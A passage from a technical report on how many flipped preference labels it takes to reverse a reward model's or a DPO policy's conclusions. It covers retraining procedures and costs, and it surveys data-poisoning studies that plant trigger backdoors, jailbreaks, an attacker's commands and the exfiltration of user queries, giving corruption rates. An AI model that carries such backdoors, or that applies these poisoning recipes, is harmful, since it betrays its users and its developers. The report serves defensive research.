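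The formula also doesn't show that trimming helps. By the same identity, $K$ flips can shift the averaged gradient of undefended DPO by at most $\sum_{j\le K}s_{(j)}/n$. That sum is already part of the first fraction, so the bound for Trim-K is always weaker than the bound for undefended DPO. Removing clean pairs may do less harm in practice than the formula allows, but a defender without clean labels can't check this. Yang and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't rank defences.

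Their experiments are more informative. They flipped 30% of 160,000 training pairs from SHP and measured the KL divergence between the resulting policy and the one that ordinary DPO learns from clean data, where 0 means no difference. The penalty in the table is an extra term that keeps the weights near those of the reference model. Chowdhury and colleagues designed the noise-corrected version of DPO for random flips.

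| Training method | Random flips | Flips of the highest-scoring pairs | Flips chosen to reach a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trim-K works very well when the attacker flips exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes. Against the targeted attack, it did worse than no defence because it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs, along with many clean ones. Noise-corrected DPO was the best method against random flips but by far the worst against targeted ones.

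On clean data, setting $K$ to 48,000 moved the policy by 0.018, and the penalty alone moved it by 0.069. For smaller attacks, this harm can exceed the benefit. In a separate test with 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets, Yang and colleagues made targeted flips in 5% of the labels. Policies trained with the penalty ended up at least about twice as far from the clean policy as those trained with ordinary DPO. A developer worried about a breakdown point of 1% or 2% might do better without the defence.

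### Guarantees that are not counts

Other theoretical work proves that a robust method recovers a good reward model or policy from corrupted data. These results depend on assumptions that a developer can rarely check, so they usually can't serve as certificates.

Mandal and colleagues consider an attacker who can rewrite a share $\varepsilon$ of the records. Their simplest method fits a reward model while leaving out the share $\varepsilon$ of pairs that are least likely under the current fit, then refits and repeats. Trim-K, by contrast, does not use how well a pair fits. They assume that rewards and the effects of actions are linear in known features, and that the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough. The guarantee limits how much expected reward the final policy loses compared with a good reference policy.

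Under one of their coverage conditions, the bound on the loss is of order $H^2k^{3/2}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an interaction and $k$ is the number of features. Cutting corruption from 4% to 1% therefore only halves the bound, which is even more sensitive to the number of features. With one step, 4,096 features and 1% corruption, the bound is about 26,000 if every hidden constant is 1. Under the same assumptions, the expected rewards of any two policies differ by at most 128. The theorem shows how the loss scales, but it doesn't usefully limit the loss at the size of a language model.

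R3M, the method in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assumes that bad labels are rare. It gives every pair its own correction term and penalizes the total size of the corrections, so that most stay at zero and the rest mark suspected errors. The theory guarantees that R3M recovers the true reward as the dataset grows, if the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the number of pairs. A constant error rate, even 1%, violates that condition. Neither R3M's guarantee nor Hölder-DPO's, which concerns the influence of flipped pairs, is stated as a number of flips.

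## Reward models: estimating the breakdown point by retraining, and what it costs

Most developers train the whole network on all of their preference pairs, and no useful lower bound on the breakdown point exists for that procedure. The gradient argument for linear models doesn't carry over. Yang and colleagues show that in more general models, the shift a flip causes usually depends on the current weights, so a developer can't add up the shifts before training. The developer can instead flip some labels, retrain and check whether the behaviour reverses. If it does, the number of flips is an upper bound on the breakdown point for that training recipe.

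### The procedure

1. Fix the probe set and the verdict before training anything. The probe set might be 200 dangerous requests, each with a refusal and a compliant answer, and the verdict might be the sign of the mean score difference, averaged over seeds.
2. Train on the original labels with at least three random seeds. If the seeds disagree about the verdict, the conclusion is too unstable for a breakdown point to mean much.
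3. Flip labels at random at several rates, retrain with the same seeds, and plot the mean score difference (the probe margin) against the rate.
4. Do the same with flips aimed at labels that support the conclusion, starting with the most influential or the most ambiguous pairs.
5. Find the two neighbouring rates between which the probe margin changes sign, and add rates between them until the bracket is narrow enough.

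Random and targeted flips need to be tested over different ranges of flip rates. Random flips leave the label majority intact on average up to 50%, so the random runs have to go that high. In the earlier vote of 300 to 100, 101 targeted flips, or 1% of the dataset, were enough to reverse the majority. A developer who started the targeted runs at 10% would miss the rate at which the reversal happens.

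Suppose the developer flips 25, 50, 100 and 200 of those 300 refusal labels, most influential first. Averaged over three seeds, the probe margin falls from 1.2 on the original labels to 0.9, 0.5, −0.2 and −1.1. The margin turns negative between 50 and 100 flips in this ordering, so 100 flips (1% of the dataset) is an upper bound on the breakdown point. 50 is not a lower bound, because flipping a different set of 50 labels might have reversed the margin. If single runs with the same number of flips vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of three has a standard error of about 0.17. The negative sign at 100 flips could then easily be noise, and the developer should either run more seeds or report 200 as the upper bound.

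To reduce the noise with little extra compute, pairs flipped at a low rate should stay flipped at every higher rate, and each corrupted run should see the data in the same order as the clean run it is compared with.

### Random swaps in HH-RLHF

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu carried out much of this procedure on HH-RLHF, with 160,800 training pairs and swap rates of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 50%. Wu trained reward models from DeBERTa-v3-base, a text encoder with 86 million parameters, using five seeds per condition, and from Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, using three seeds per condition. Each run made one pass through the data. Two additional targeted conditions brought the total to 56 trained models, all tested on the same 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

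The measured margin was the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers on those test pairs. In the fitted curves, DeBERTa lost half its margin when 16.3% of labels were corrupted (±0.4 across seeds), and Gemma lost half at 32.6% (±3.2). The random-flip formula multiplies a majority's excess over one half by $1-2p$, so it predicts a halving at 25%. Errors already in the labels don't change that prediction, because they shrink the clean and corrupted margins by the same factor.

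A score gap is a log-odds, though, and log-odds shrink faster than the excess when labels are nearly unanimous. If 94% of clean labels agree, the Bradley-Terry gap halves at about 16%, which would match DeBERTa's result, but HH-RLHF labels are much less consistent than that. Gemma's figure is harder to explain, because a model that reproduced the label frequencies exactly would reach its halving point at 25% or earlier. The figure also falls between 30% and 50%, where Wu trained no models, so it depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Wu suggests that larger models are more robust, but the two models also differ in architecture and learning rate. The safest reading is that 25% is a fair rough guide and that changing the model can move the halving point by a factor of two.

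Neither figure is a breakdown point. With half the labels swapped, DeBERTa's margin was about zero but had not changed sign. The share of test pairs it got right with high confidence fell from 39% to almost nothing, while confident mistakes did not become more common.

A conclusion about a particular behaviour could still reverse at a lower flip rate. As corruption rose from 0 to 30%, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29. At 50%, where the labels carried no information, longer answers still tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.39). Refusals are often shorter than compliant answers, so a reward model that relies on length could start to score compliance higher at a random flip rate below 50%, even though most labels still favoured refusing. Wu did not test this, but plotting the margin on a refusal probe set would show whether it happens.

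### Why accuracy is a poor quantity to track

DeBERTa's accuracy on the test pairs fell by 0.9 percentage points at 10% corruption, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. At 50% it fell by 17.4 points, to chance level. A developer watching accuracy alone would probably not have noticed the 10% corruption.

Yet at 10% corruption, the corrupted model disagreed with the clean one about which answer was better on 11.3% of test pairs. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of this disagreement is probably ordinary variation between training runs, but accuracy alone would not show it, whatever the cause.

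Accuracy is also an average over all topics. Suppose 4% of test pairs concern dangerous requests and the reward model agrees with the annotators on 75% of those pairs. If it reversed its preference on every such pair, it would agree with the annotators on only 25%, and overall accuracy would fall by 2 points. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by more than that at a swap rate of 20%, although its preferences did not reverse overall.

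Statistical tests do much better with a clean model for comparison. McNemar's test uses only the pairs that exactly one of two models gets right. It detected the corruption in 64% of comparisons between single models at a 10% swap rate and in all of them at 20%. A developer who follows the procedure above has the clean model, but an outside auditor of a finished reward model usually doesn't.

The probe margin is better because its sign gives the conclusion and its size shows how close that conclusion is to reversing. But scores shrink towards zero as corruption increases, so a smaller margin may partly reflect a change of scale. Dividing the margin by the spread of the model's scores corrects for this. A few answers with extreme rewards can also determine the mean margin, as in the earlier example of a refusal with a reward of −40. Reporting the share of probe prompts on which the refusal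 gets the higher reward guards against this.

### Close pairs and clear pairs

The two targeted conditions each swapped 30% of the labels, one on the pairs with the largest score margins (the clear pairs) and the other on those with the smallest (the close pairs). For both reward models, swapping the clear pairs left the margin largely intact, while swapping the close pairs nearly eliminated it. With the close pairs swapped, DeBERTa disagreed with the clean model on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random. With the clear pairs swapped, it disagreed on 23%, compared with 20% for random swaps at the same rate.

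Linear theory predicts the opposite, that flipping clear pairs does the most damage. In a linear reward model, a flip shifts the gradient by the pair's feature difference, and the part of that shift opposing the learned weights is proportional to the pair's margin. In the earlier experiment on Reddit preferences, flipping the pairs with the largest feature differences did much more harm than flipping at random. The total effect of a flip in the linear case doesn't depend on how confident the model is, although Wu argues that close pairs supply most of the learning signal.

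Networks trained end to end may behave differently, or the result may be specific to HH-RLHF. Until someone repeats it, a developer should run both versions. They also have to define "close" in advance. If the ranking uses signed margins, the lowest group includes pairs on which the clean model disagrees with the label, and flipping those labels makes them agree with the model.

### From scores to chosen answers

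Wu also tested whether corrupted reward models choose worse answers in best-of-N selection, where a language model writes N answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Gemma-3n-E4B wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each corrupted reward model picked from sets of 1 to 64 of these answers, and Wu scored the picks with the clean reward model.

Selecting answers with the clean model raised this score by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption increased and was effectively zero at 50%, where choosing the top-scoring answer was no better than choosing at random. Every corrupted model's own scores still rose with N, because the highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the highest of any 4 among them, even if the scores are meaningless. A developer who monitors only the reward a policy earns would see steady improvement whether the reward model was clean or corrupted.

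The test uses the clean model as its standard of quality, so it can't reveal faults that the clean and corrupted models share. It measures a decline in average quality. To look for a reversal instead, a developer could use dangerous requests as prompts and count how often the selected answer is a refusal.

### DPO under rising flip rates

DPO has no separate reward model, so each point on the curve requires training the language model itself. *When Human Preferences Flip* did this for Pythia-1B, with flips that depended on the content of each pair. A simulated annotator assigned each pair a flip probability based on features such as answer length, and every pair above 80% was flipped. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs that the trained model ranks correctly. The win rate compares the trained model with the model before DPO, using another language model as judge and counting ties as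 half.

| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback accuracy | UltraFeedback win rate | HH_Golden accuracy | HH_Golden win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.0% | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 60.1% | 93.5% | 34.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 56.4% | 83.5% | 30.0% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 64.7% | 73.3% | 21.1% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 64.4% | 58.6% | 26.9% |

The conclusion "DPO improved the model" holds when the win rate is above 50%. On HH_Golden, it was already false at the lowest corruption rate tested, 10% of the labels, so its breakdown point for this recipe is at most 10%. Accuracy at that rate was still 93.5%. On UltraFeedback, the conclusion still held at 40% corruption, when accuracy was close to chance, so accuracy would have misled a developer on both datasets.

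The UltraFeedback win rate also rises again, by 8 points, between flip rates of 20% and 30%. With 1,000 prompts the sampling error is about 1.5 points, so the choice of prompts doesn't explain the rise. Variation between training runs might, or the flips may have led the model to a style that the judge scores higher. A binary search for the breakdown point can go wrong here, because it assumes that the behaviour changes in only one direction as the flip rate increases.

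Random flips produce a smoother decline. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, with three seeds per flip rate. They measured win rates against a model trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels, so 50% means no loss of quality.

| Training method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
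| Ordinary DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | n/a | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| DPO with smoothed labels | n/a | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO use the model's own margins to reduce or reverse the weight of suspicious labels. Both perform as well with 30% of labels flipped as with none, but they also beat ordinary DPO on clean labels, so some of their advantage does not come from handling the added flips. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11–13% of the clean ones. Having only one label per pair limits how well any method can do. If annotators prefer one answer 73% of the time, even a detector given the true scores would misjudge at least 27% of such labels when flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely.

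All the added flips were random, so these flat curves don't imply a high breakdown point. A method that tolerates random flips may still fail when an attacker chooses them, which is the main reason to test both random and adversarial flips.

Accuracy starts to fall at a lower flip rate when the model's internal representations of preferred and rejected statements are closer together. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on sets of statements that express or reject a given attitude. They used three loss functions (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and raised the flip rate from 0 to 50% in steps of 5 points, with ten runs at each rate. Accuracy stayed flat up to a higher flip rate on "willingness to make acausal trades", where the average representations of the two kinds of statement were 18.3 apart, than on "desire to remove safety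 precautions", where they were 5.1 apart. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the statements more widely for both attitudes and was more robust to flipped labels, while a smaller model was less robust.

Under their theory, the number of pairs needed to stay accurate grows at least roughly as $1/(1-2p)^2$, where $p$ is the flip rate. That is about 6 times as many pairs as with clean labels when the flip rate is 30%, and 25 times as many when it is 40%. Measuring the separation takes one pass over the data and no training, so it is a quick way to find behaviours that deserve a closer look.

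### What thirty runs cost

Testing five corruption rates with three seeds and two kinds of corruption takes 30 training runs. If one of the rates is zero, the same three clean models can be used for both kinds, which reduces the total to 27.

Wu names the hardware, A800 GPUs for DeBERTa and consumer RTX 5090s for Gemma, but gives no training times, so the figures below are rough estimates. They are based on the standard rule that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and on the assumption that a GPU sustains 100 trillion operations per second and rents for $3 an hour. HH-RLHF has 160,800 pairs of answers, and each answer with its prompt is at most 512 tokens, so one pass covers at most 165 million tokens.

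| Reward model | GPU-hours per run | GPU-hours for 30 runs | Cost of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million parameters | 0.25 | 7 | $20 |
| 2 billion | 5.5 | 165 | $500 |
| 8 billion | 22 | 660 | $2,000 |
| 70 billion | 190 | 5,800 | $17,000 |

One published timing supports the order of magnitude of the table's estimate. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter language model. Computing and compressing one gradient per pair for 100,000 pairs took 11.1 hours in total. At that rate, 160,800 pairs would take about 18 hours, compared with 22 in the table. Actual computing time could easily be twice as high, because large models have to be spread over many GPUs, some memory-saving methods add about a third to the computation, and small models rarely use a GPU's full capacity.

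The halving points for models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters differed by a factor of two on the same data, so an estimate from a small reward model applies only to that model. Testing on a small model first can still reveal a badly chosen probe set before the expensive runs begin.

### What influence functions save

Choosing targeted flips by brute force would mean retraining once per pair. For 100,000 pairs and an 8-billion-parameter model, that would take more than 150 GPU-years by the same arithmetic. Influence functions estimate the effect of flipping each pair from a single trained model.

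Let $m$ be the probe margin, $z_i$ the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers in pair $i$, and $H$ the curvature matrix of the summed training loss. To first order, flipping the label of pair $i$ changes the probe margin by

$$\Delta m\approx-\nabla m^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla z_i ,$$

and deleting the pair changes it by $\sigma(-z_i)$ times as much. The usual influence scores describe deletion, so, as with leaderboard votes, they rank confident pairs too low for a search over flips.

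The difficulty is inverting $H$, which has a row and a column for every trained parameter. Min and colleagues start from DataInf, an existing approximation that replaces the inverse with products between gradients. They then compress each gradient from 42 million numbers to 65,000 by shuffling the entries and adding them up in groups with random signs. For 100,000 pairs, this reduces storage from 16 terabytes to about 26 gigabytes. Compression took 11.1 hours and scoring every pair then took 92 seconds, whereas DataInf alone took 28.8 hours. The compressed gradients can be reused, so scoring the pairs with another probe set takes minutes.

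To test the scores, Min and colleagues took 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs and flipped either 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers or 4.2% to favour more sycophantic ones. A randomly chosen flipped pair had a worse influence score than a randomly chosen clean pair 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, compared with about 60% for simpler detectors. Fifty carefully chosen validation pairs were enough, but the figure dropped to 62% when the validation pairs came from another dataset. In the unaltered data, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 worst-scoring pairs to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs.

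The scores can be used to find bad labels. Finding the labels whose corruption would do the most harm is a different task. The scores' error relative to exact influence is unknown because exact influence can't feasibly be computed at this size. The closest evidence is that flipping the labels of the worst-scoring pairs and retraining improved accuracy on the validation pairs.

### How far to trust the scores

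Tests on language models outside reward modelling are less encouraging. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones. The harmful examples caused the harmful behaviour, since fine-tuning on harmless data alone left the model safe. When half the data was harmful, three influence methods ranked a harmful example first in 93–95% of cases. When 8% was harmful, they did so in 0.1–7.3% of cases, which is no better than picking at random. Searching for training examples with similar internal representations still succeeded 98% of the time. A breakdown search usually has to find rare examples, because the pairs relevant to a dangerous behaviour may be only a few percent of the dataset.

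Li and colleagues blame errors in approximating the inverse of $H$, fine-tuning that stops before the loss reaches a minimum, and a loose connection between changes in the weights and changes in behaviour. More recently, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that carry a given grammatical pattern or fact, so they knew which data had taught it. The examples that scored as influential were relevant on average, but did not always contain the pattern or fact.

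*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful result for label flips. The researchers used influence scores to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data for four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, aiming to change how often the models decline to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in those examples shifted the behaviour in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting random examples did. The same contrast appeared for safety refusals.

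Flipping a label is more like rewriting a record than deleting it, because it reverses the preference the model learns from it. Influence scores may therefore be good at choosing which labels to flip even when their numerical predictions are wrong. This extrapolates from ordinary fine-tuning to preference pairs. A predicted breakdown point needs to be checked by retraining on the flipped labels before it is reported, since retraining confirmed only 51–87% of the proposed sets in the earlier tests on small text classifiers.

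The retraining should include a control. If flipping 100 refusal labels chosen by influence reverses the behaviour, the developer should also retrain with 100 randomly chosen refusal labels flipped. If that reverses the behaviour too, the influence scores have added nothing, and flipping fewer labels would probably be enough.

### What to run and how often

Some of this takes little enough compute to repeat for every new version of a dataset. Once the features are stored, refitting only the final layer of a frozen language model takes minutes at most, so a developer can try hundreds of candidate sets. These results only suggest candidates, because a set that reverses the result with a frozen model may not reverse it when the whole network is trained, and a smaller set may be enough to reverse the fully trained network. The full 30 runs on a reward model of up to 2 billion parameters cost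 a few hundred dollars.

For an 8-billion-parameter reward model, the full procedure is reasonable before a major release or after a change of annotation supplier. For a 70-billion-parameter model, it makes more sense to take the best candidate set from a smaller model and test it with three corrupted and three clean training runs, which would cost about $3,500 by the estimates above. If the set fails to reverse the larger model, the developer has no upper bound on that model's breakdown point and has to enlarge the set or search again.

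Retraining once per record, or once for every possible set of records, is infeasible at any of these sizes. Repeating full reinforcement learning for all 30 reward models is also unrealistic, since each policy run has to generate and score new answers throughout training. Best-of-N selection is a workable substitute because the answers can be reused, as Wu's 12,800 were for every reward model in the test. However, it doesn't reproduce the way a policy gradually learns to exploit a reward model's weaknesses. A developer with the budget for one more check could train two policies, one with the clean reward model and one with a reward model just past the reversal, and compare them on the probe prompts. Without that comparison, the reported breakdown point applies only to the reward model, because the final policy hasn't been tested.

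## What deliberate poisoning experiments found

Since 2023, security researchers have run expensive versions of this test with deliberately corrupted data, often checking the final policy as well as the reward model. The lowest corruption rate at which the unwanted behaviour appears is the *poisoning threshold*. Many of these experiments plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that a model shows only when the prompt contains a certain word or phrase, called the trigger.

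### From the reward model to the policy

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, poisoned the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, which has about 42,500 pairs. They added a trigger word to a random share of the prompts, swapped the labels on those pairs, and trained reward models from Llama 2 on the result. With 212 corrupted pairs, or 0.5%, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on triggered prompts fell from 73% to 42.5%, so it scored the harmful answer above the harmless one more than half the time. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger didn't fall. Since 0.5% was the lowest rate they tried, the rate needed to push accuracy on triggered prompts below 50% could be lower.

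The policy was harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this step, and the backdoor appeared only when they corrupted 5% of the pairs, about 2,100. Corrupting 3% was enough if they trained the policy for two epochs, or if all the corrupted pairs concerned one topic (murder), although the single-topic backdoor spread little to other topics.

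One reason for the tenfold gap is that a dishonest annotator can mislabel the answers in the dataset but can't control what the policy produces later. The policy has to produce a harmful answer to a triggered prompt on its own before the reward model can reward it. The corruption rate also determines how often triggered prompts appear in policy training, because Rando and Tramèr reused the reward model's prompts there. Fresh prompts would not have contained the trigger, and the threshold would presumably have been higher than 5%.

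*On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes RankPoison, an attack that needs no trigger. It flips labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 330,000 pairs, to make a model's answers longer. With 5% of labels flipped, the policy wrote a longer answer than a cleanly trained policy on 73% of test prompts. When the researchers picked the 5% at random from the suitable pairs, the figure was 57%. Flipping 1% didn't work, and the researchers estimated the minimum at 3%, or roughly 9,900 labels.

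The reward model behind the 73% figure scored the longer of two answers higher in only 50.2% of test pairs, up from 41.5% for the clean model. It had lost its preference for shorter answers and gained little preference for longer ones, but that was enough to make the policy's answers clearly longer. At this poisoning rate, the conclusion that the reward model favours shorter answers had barely reversed.

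Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, report the lowest threshold for plain label flips. They tried to promote a single answer, the one a clean reward model scored lowest, in a 30,000-pair version of the same dataset. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, about 90, was enough for that answer to outscore everything they compared it with. In a separate test with a randomly chosen target answer, the final policy gave that answer 93% of the time when 1% of the labels were flipped and 99% when 5% were flipped, compared with less than 1% without the attack.

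These language-model figures come from one run. Wu and colleagues attribute them largely to the dataset, which contains many near-identical answers, so the attacker can flip a cluster of labels that all affect the target. Their attacks were much weaker elsewhere. In two of three simulated robot-control tasks, the success rate was just over 50% with 10% of the labels flipped.

### When policy training strengthens the corruption

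Policy training can also make a planted preference stronger. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) added pairs whose preferred answers praised or criticized a named entity, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, with 2,000 pairs going into the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF (4.6%) and 3,500 into Stanford Human Preferences (1%). The reward model then chose a planted answer over the one people had preferred in 88% of HH-RLHF test comparisons, up from 22%, and in 90% of Stanford Human Preferences test comparisons, up from 65%. Only the HH-RLHF result is a reversal, because the clean reward model for Stanford Human Preferences already favoured those machine-written answers.

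They then trained policies for three rounds on answers chosen by best-of-N selection, with 32 answers per prompt. In 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, entity and sentiment, the planted content became steadily more common and ended up in at least 10% of answers. In ten of those 18, it ended up in at least 95%. In five of the other six, it never got above 3%.

The attacks' success depended on how often the policy produced the planted content before selection began. Every attack succeeded when more than 5.3% of the starting model's answers contained it. If answers are independent, a 5.3% rate gives an 82% chance that at least one of 32 contains the planted content, and a corrupted reward model will usually pick that one. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 3%, so the reward model rarely has such an answer to pick. Baumgärtner and colleagues had also added planted answers to the initial fine-tuning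 data, which raised the starting rate. An attacker who could alter only the reward model's data would need to target a behaviour that the policy already shows occasionally.

### DPO

In DPO the policy learns directly from the pairs, so it doesn't have to discover the poisoned behavior for the attack to work. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) repeated the trigger attack on the same harmlessness data with DPO. GPT-4 rated answers to triggered prompts from 1 to 5 for harm. With 4% of the pairs corrupted at random, Llama 2 7B reached a rating of 3.4 after five epochs. When the pairs were selected using a clean model's scores, corrupting only 0.5% of them, again 212 pairs, produced the same rating.

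Pathmanathan and colleagues present this as evidence that DPO is more vulnerable than PPO. But when the pairs were chosen at random, DPO needed 4–5% of the data to be poisoned, about the same as Rando and Tramèr needed for PPO, so most of the difference comes from how the pairs were selected. When Rando and Tramèr corrupted 0.5% of the data, however, selecting the pairs with the largest gap in harmfulness damaged the reward model slightly less than selecting pairs at random.

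The 0.5% figure also depends on long training and on the model. After two epochs the rating was 2.1, hardly different from the 2.0 for random pairs. A separate harm score from a clean reward model rose from 1.6 at 0.5% corruption to 4.6 at 1% for Mistral 7B, but only from 2.5 to 3.0 for Llama 2.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison in *PoisonBench*, which covers 22 models trained with DPO. In one test, they rewrote the preferred answer in 3% of HH-RLHF pairs to mention a given name or topic, and added a trigger to the prompt. Averaged over four targets, the trigger made Yi-1.5-9B mention the target in an additional 0.7% of its answers and Qwen-1.5-14B in an additional 82%. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others. In a second test, they swapped labels in 5% of UltraFeedback pairs, and the trigger lowered helpfulness scores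 by 21 to 58 points but honesty scores by at most 12.

Fu and colleagues also varied the rate from 0.01% to 5% and report a log-linear relation between the rate $r$ and the frequency $f$ of the planted name. For Llama-3-8B and the name Tesla, they fit

$$\log f = 143.37\,r-7.41 .$$

The formula gives a frequency of 0.06% with no corruption, and each additional percentage point of corrupted pairs multiplies that frequency by about 4.2. The formula has no threshold, so a developer has to choose one, such as the corruption rate at which half of the answers contain the name, which is 4.7% here.

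For this case, the formula from Fu and colleagues implies that corrupting 0.1% of the pairs raises the frequency only from 0.06% to 0.07%. That is at odds with their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can change a model's behaviour substantially. The formula is also unreliable at high poisoning rates. For Llama-3-8B and the name Trump, it predicts a frequency of 189% at a poisoning rate of 3%, where the measured increase was 86 percentage points.

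A more recent experiment measured both which answers a model ranks higher and what it writes. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies poisoned fine-tuning data, but it includes an October 2026 test that corrupted 10% of the pairs in a DPO run so that the preferred answers on AI-related prompts expressed a negative view of AI. After training, Pythia-2.8B gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative in 98.7% of the corrupted pairs, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in 99.6%. On new prompts about AI, only 30% of Pythia's answers and 7% of Qwen's expressed the planted view.

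Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because DPO trains a model to rank one answer above another, and a model can learn that ranking while making both answers less likely. However, the first measurement used training pairs and the second used new prompts, so part of the gap could be ordinary failure to generalize. Testing whether the model ranked new pairs the same way would have shown how much. A developer who checks a DPO model only by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers could still conclude that a behaviour has reversed when the model rarely produces the reversed behaviour. Each result comes from a single run.

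### Corruption that enters before preference training

Corruption can also enter through data other than preference data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues planted documents in a 100-billion-token pretraining corpus and kept all later training clean. Their models learned to operate a computer through typed commands, and the planted documents were designed to make them run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts with one type of trigger and 10.5% with another.

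Later training did little to weaken the triggers. The stronger trigger worked on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The weaker one worked on 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5% at the same stages. The rates also rose with model size. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the stronger trigger worked on 13.1% of prompts.

At poisoning rates below 0.1%, Hu and colleagues tested only the weaker trigger, with one training run per rate. Success fell from 20.0% in the comparable run at 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%, and was 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents). The last two figures are roughly 8 and 14 prompts out of 1,000, so the apparent rise is probably noise. The backdoor was very weak but real, since the model never ran the command on these tasks without the trigger. The measure is also generous, because a prompt counted as a success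 if any of 32 tries worked. A rate of 1.4% could mean that as few as 0.04% of individual tries succeeded.

Training on clean data can strengthen a backdoor left by poisoned data, as Lai, Carlini and colleagues showed in November 2026 in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*. They added corrupted examples to the fine-tuning data of Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 so that the models would occasionally send a user's question to a server run by the attacker. After fine-tuning, the models did so on 0–0.2% of prompts. Ordinary reinforcement learning with clean data then raised the rate to 40–98% on training prompts and 13–30% on new ones.

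The server returned correct answers, so using it earned more reward than trying to solve the problem unaided. Qwen3-8B never contacted the server in the first 144 steps of training, so a test at that point would have missed the behaviour, but by step 300 it was contacting the server on nearly every training prompt. The attack does need unusual conditions, including a live server that the model can reach during training. It also needs enough corrupted fine-tuning examples. When Lai and colleagues lowered their share to 2%, reinforcement learning didn't amplify the behaviour.

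In Hu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the planted command did not help with the tasks, which may be why its frequency stayed about the same during reinforcement learning. A threshold measured at one training stage can therefore be too low or too high for the next, depending on whether later training rewards the behaviour and whether the model shows it often enough for it to be rewarded.

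### The thresholds side by side

The table gives the lowest rate at which each experiment produced a clear effect, or the only rate it tested. "Trigger" means the researchers also changed the prompts. Counts in brackets are approximate except for 212, 2,000, 2,500 and 3,500.

| Study | Year | Dataset | Model | What was corrupted | Rate | Outcome | Measured in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | 2023 | HH-RLHF, harmlessness | Llama 2 7B | Labels, with trigger | 0.5% (212) | Accuracy on triggered prompts fell from 73% to 42.5% | Reward model |
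| Rando and Tramèr | 2023 | HH-RLHF, harmlessness | Llama 2 7B and 13B | Labels, with trigger | 5% (2,100) | Harmful answers to triggered prompts | Policy, PPO |
| Wang and colleagues | 2023 | PKU-SafeRLHF | LLaMA 7B | Labels | 3% (9,900) | Longer answers on most prompts | Policy, PPO |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | 2024 | HH-RLHF, helpfulness | FLAN-T5 3B | Added pairs | 4.6% (2,000) | Planted answer preferred in 88% of comparisons, up from 22% | Reward model |
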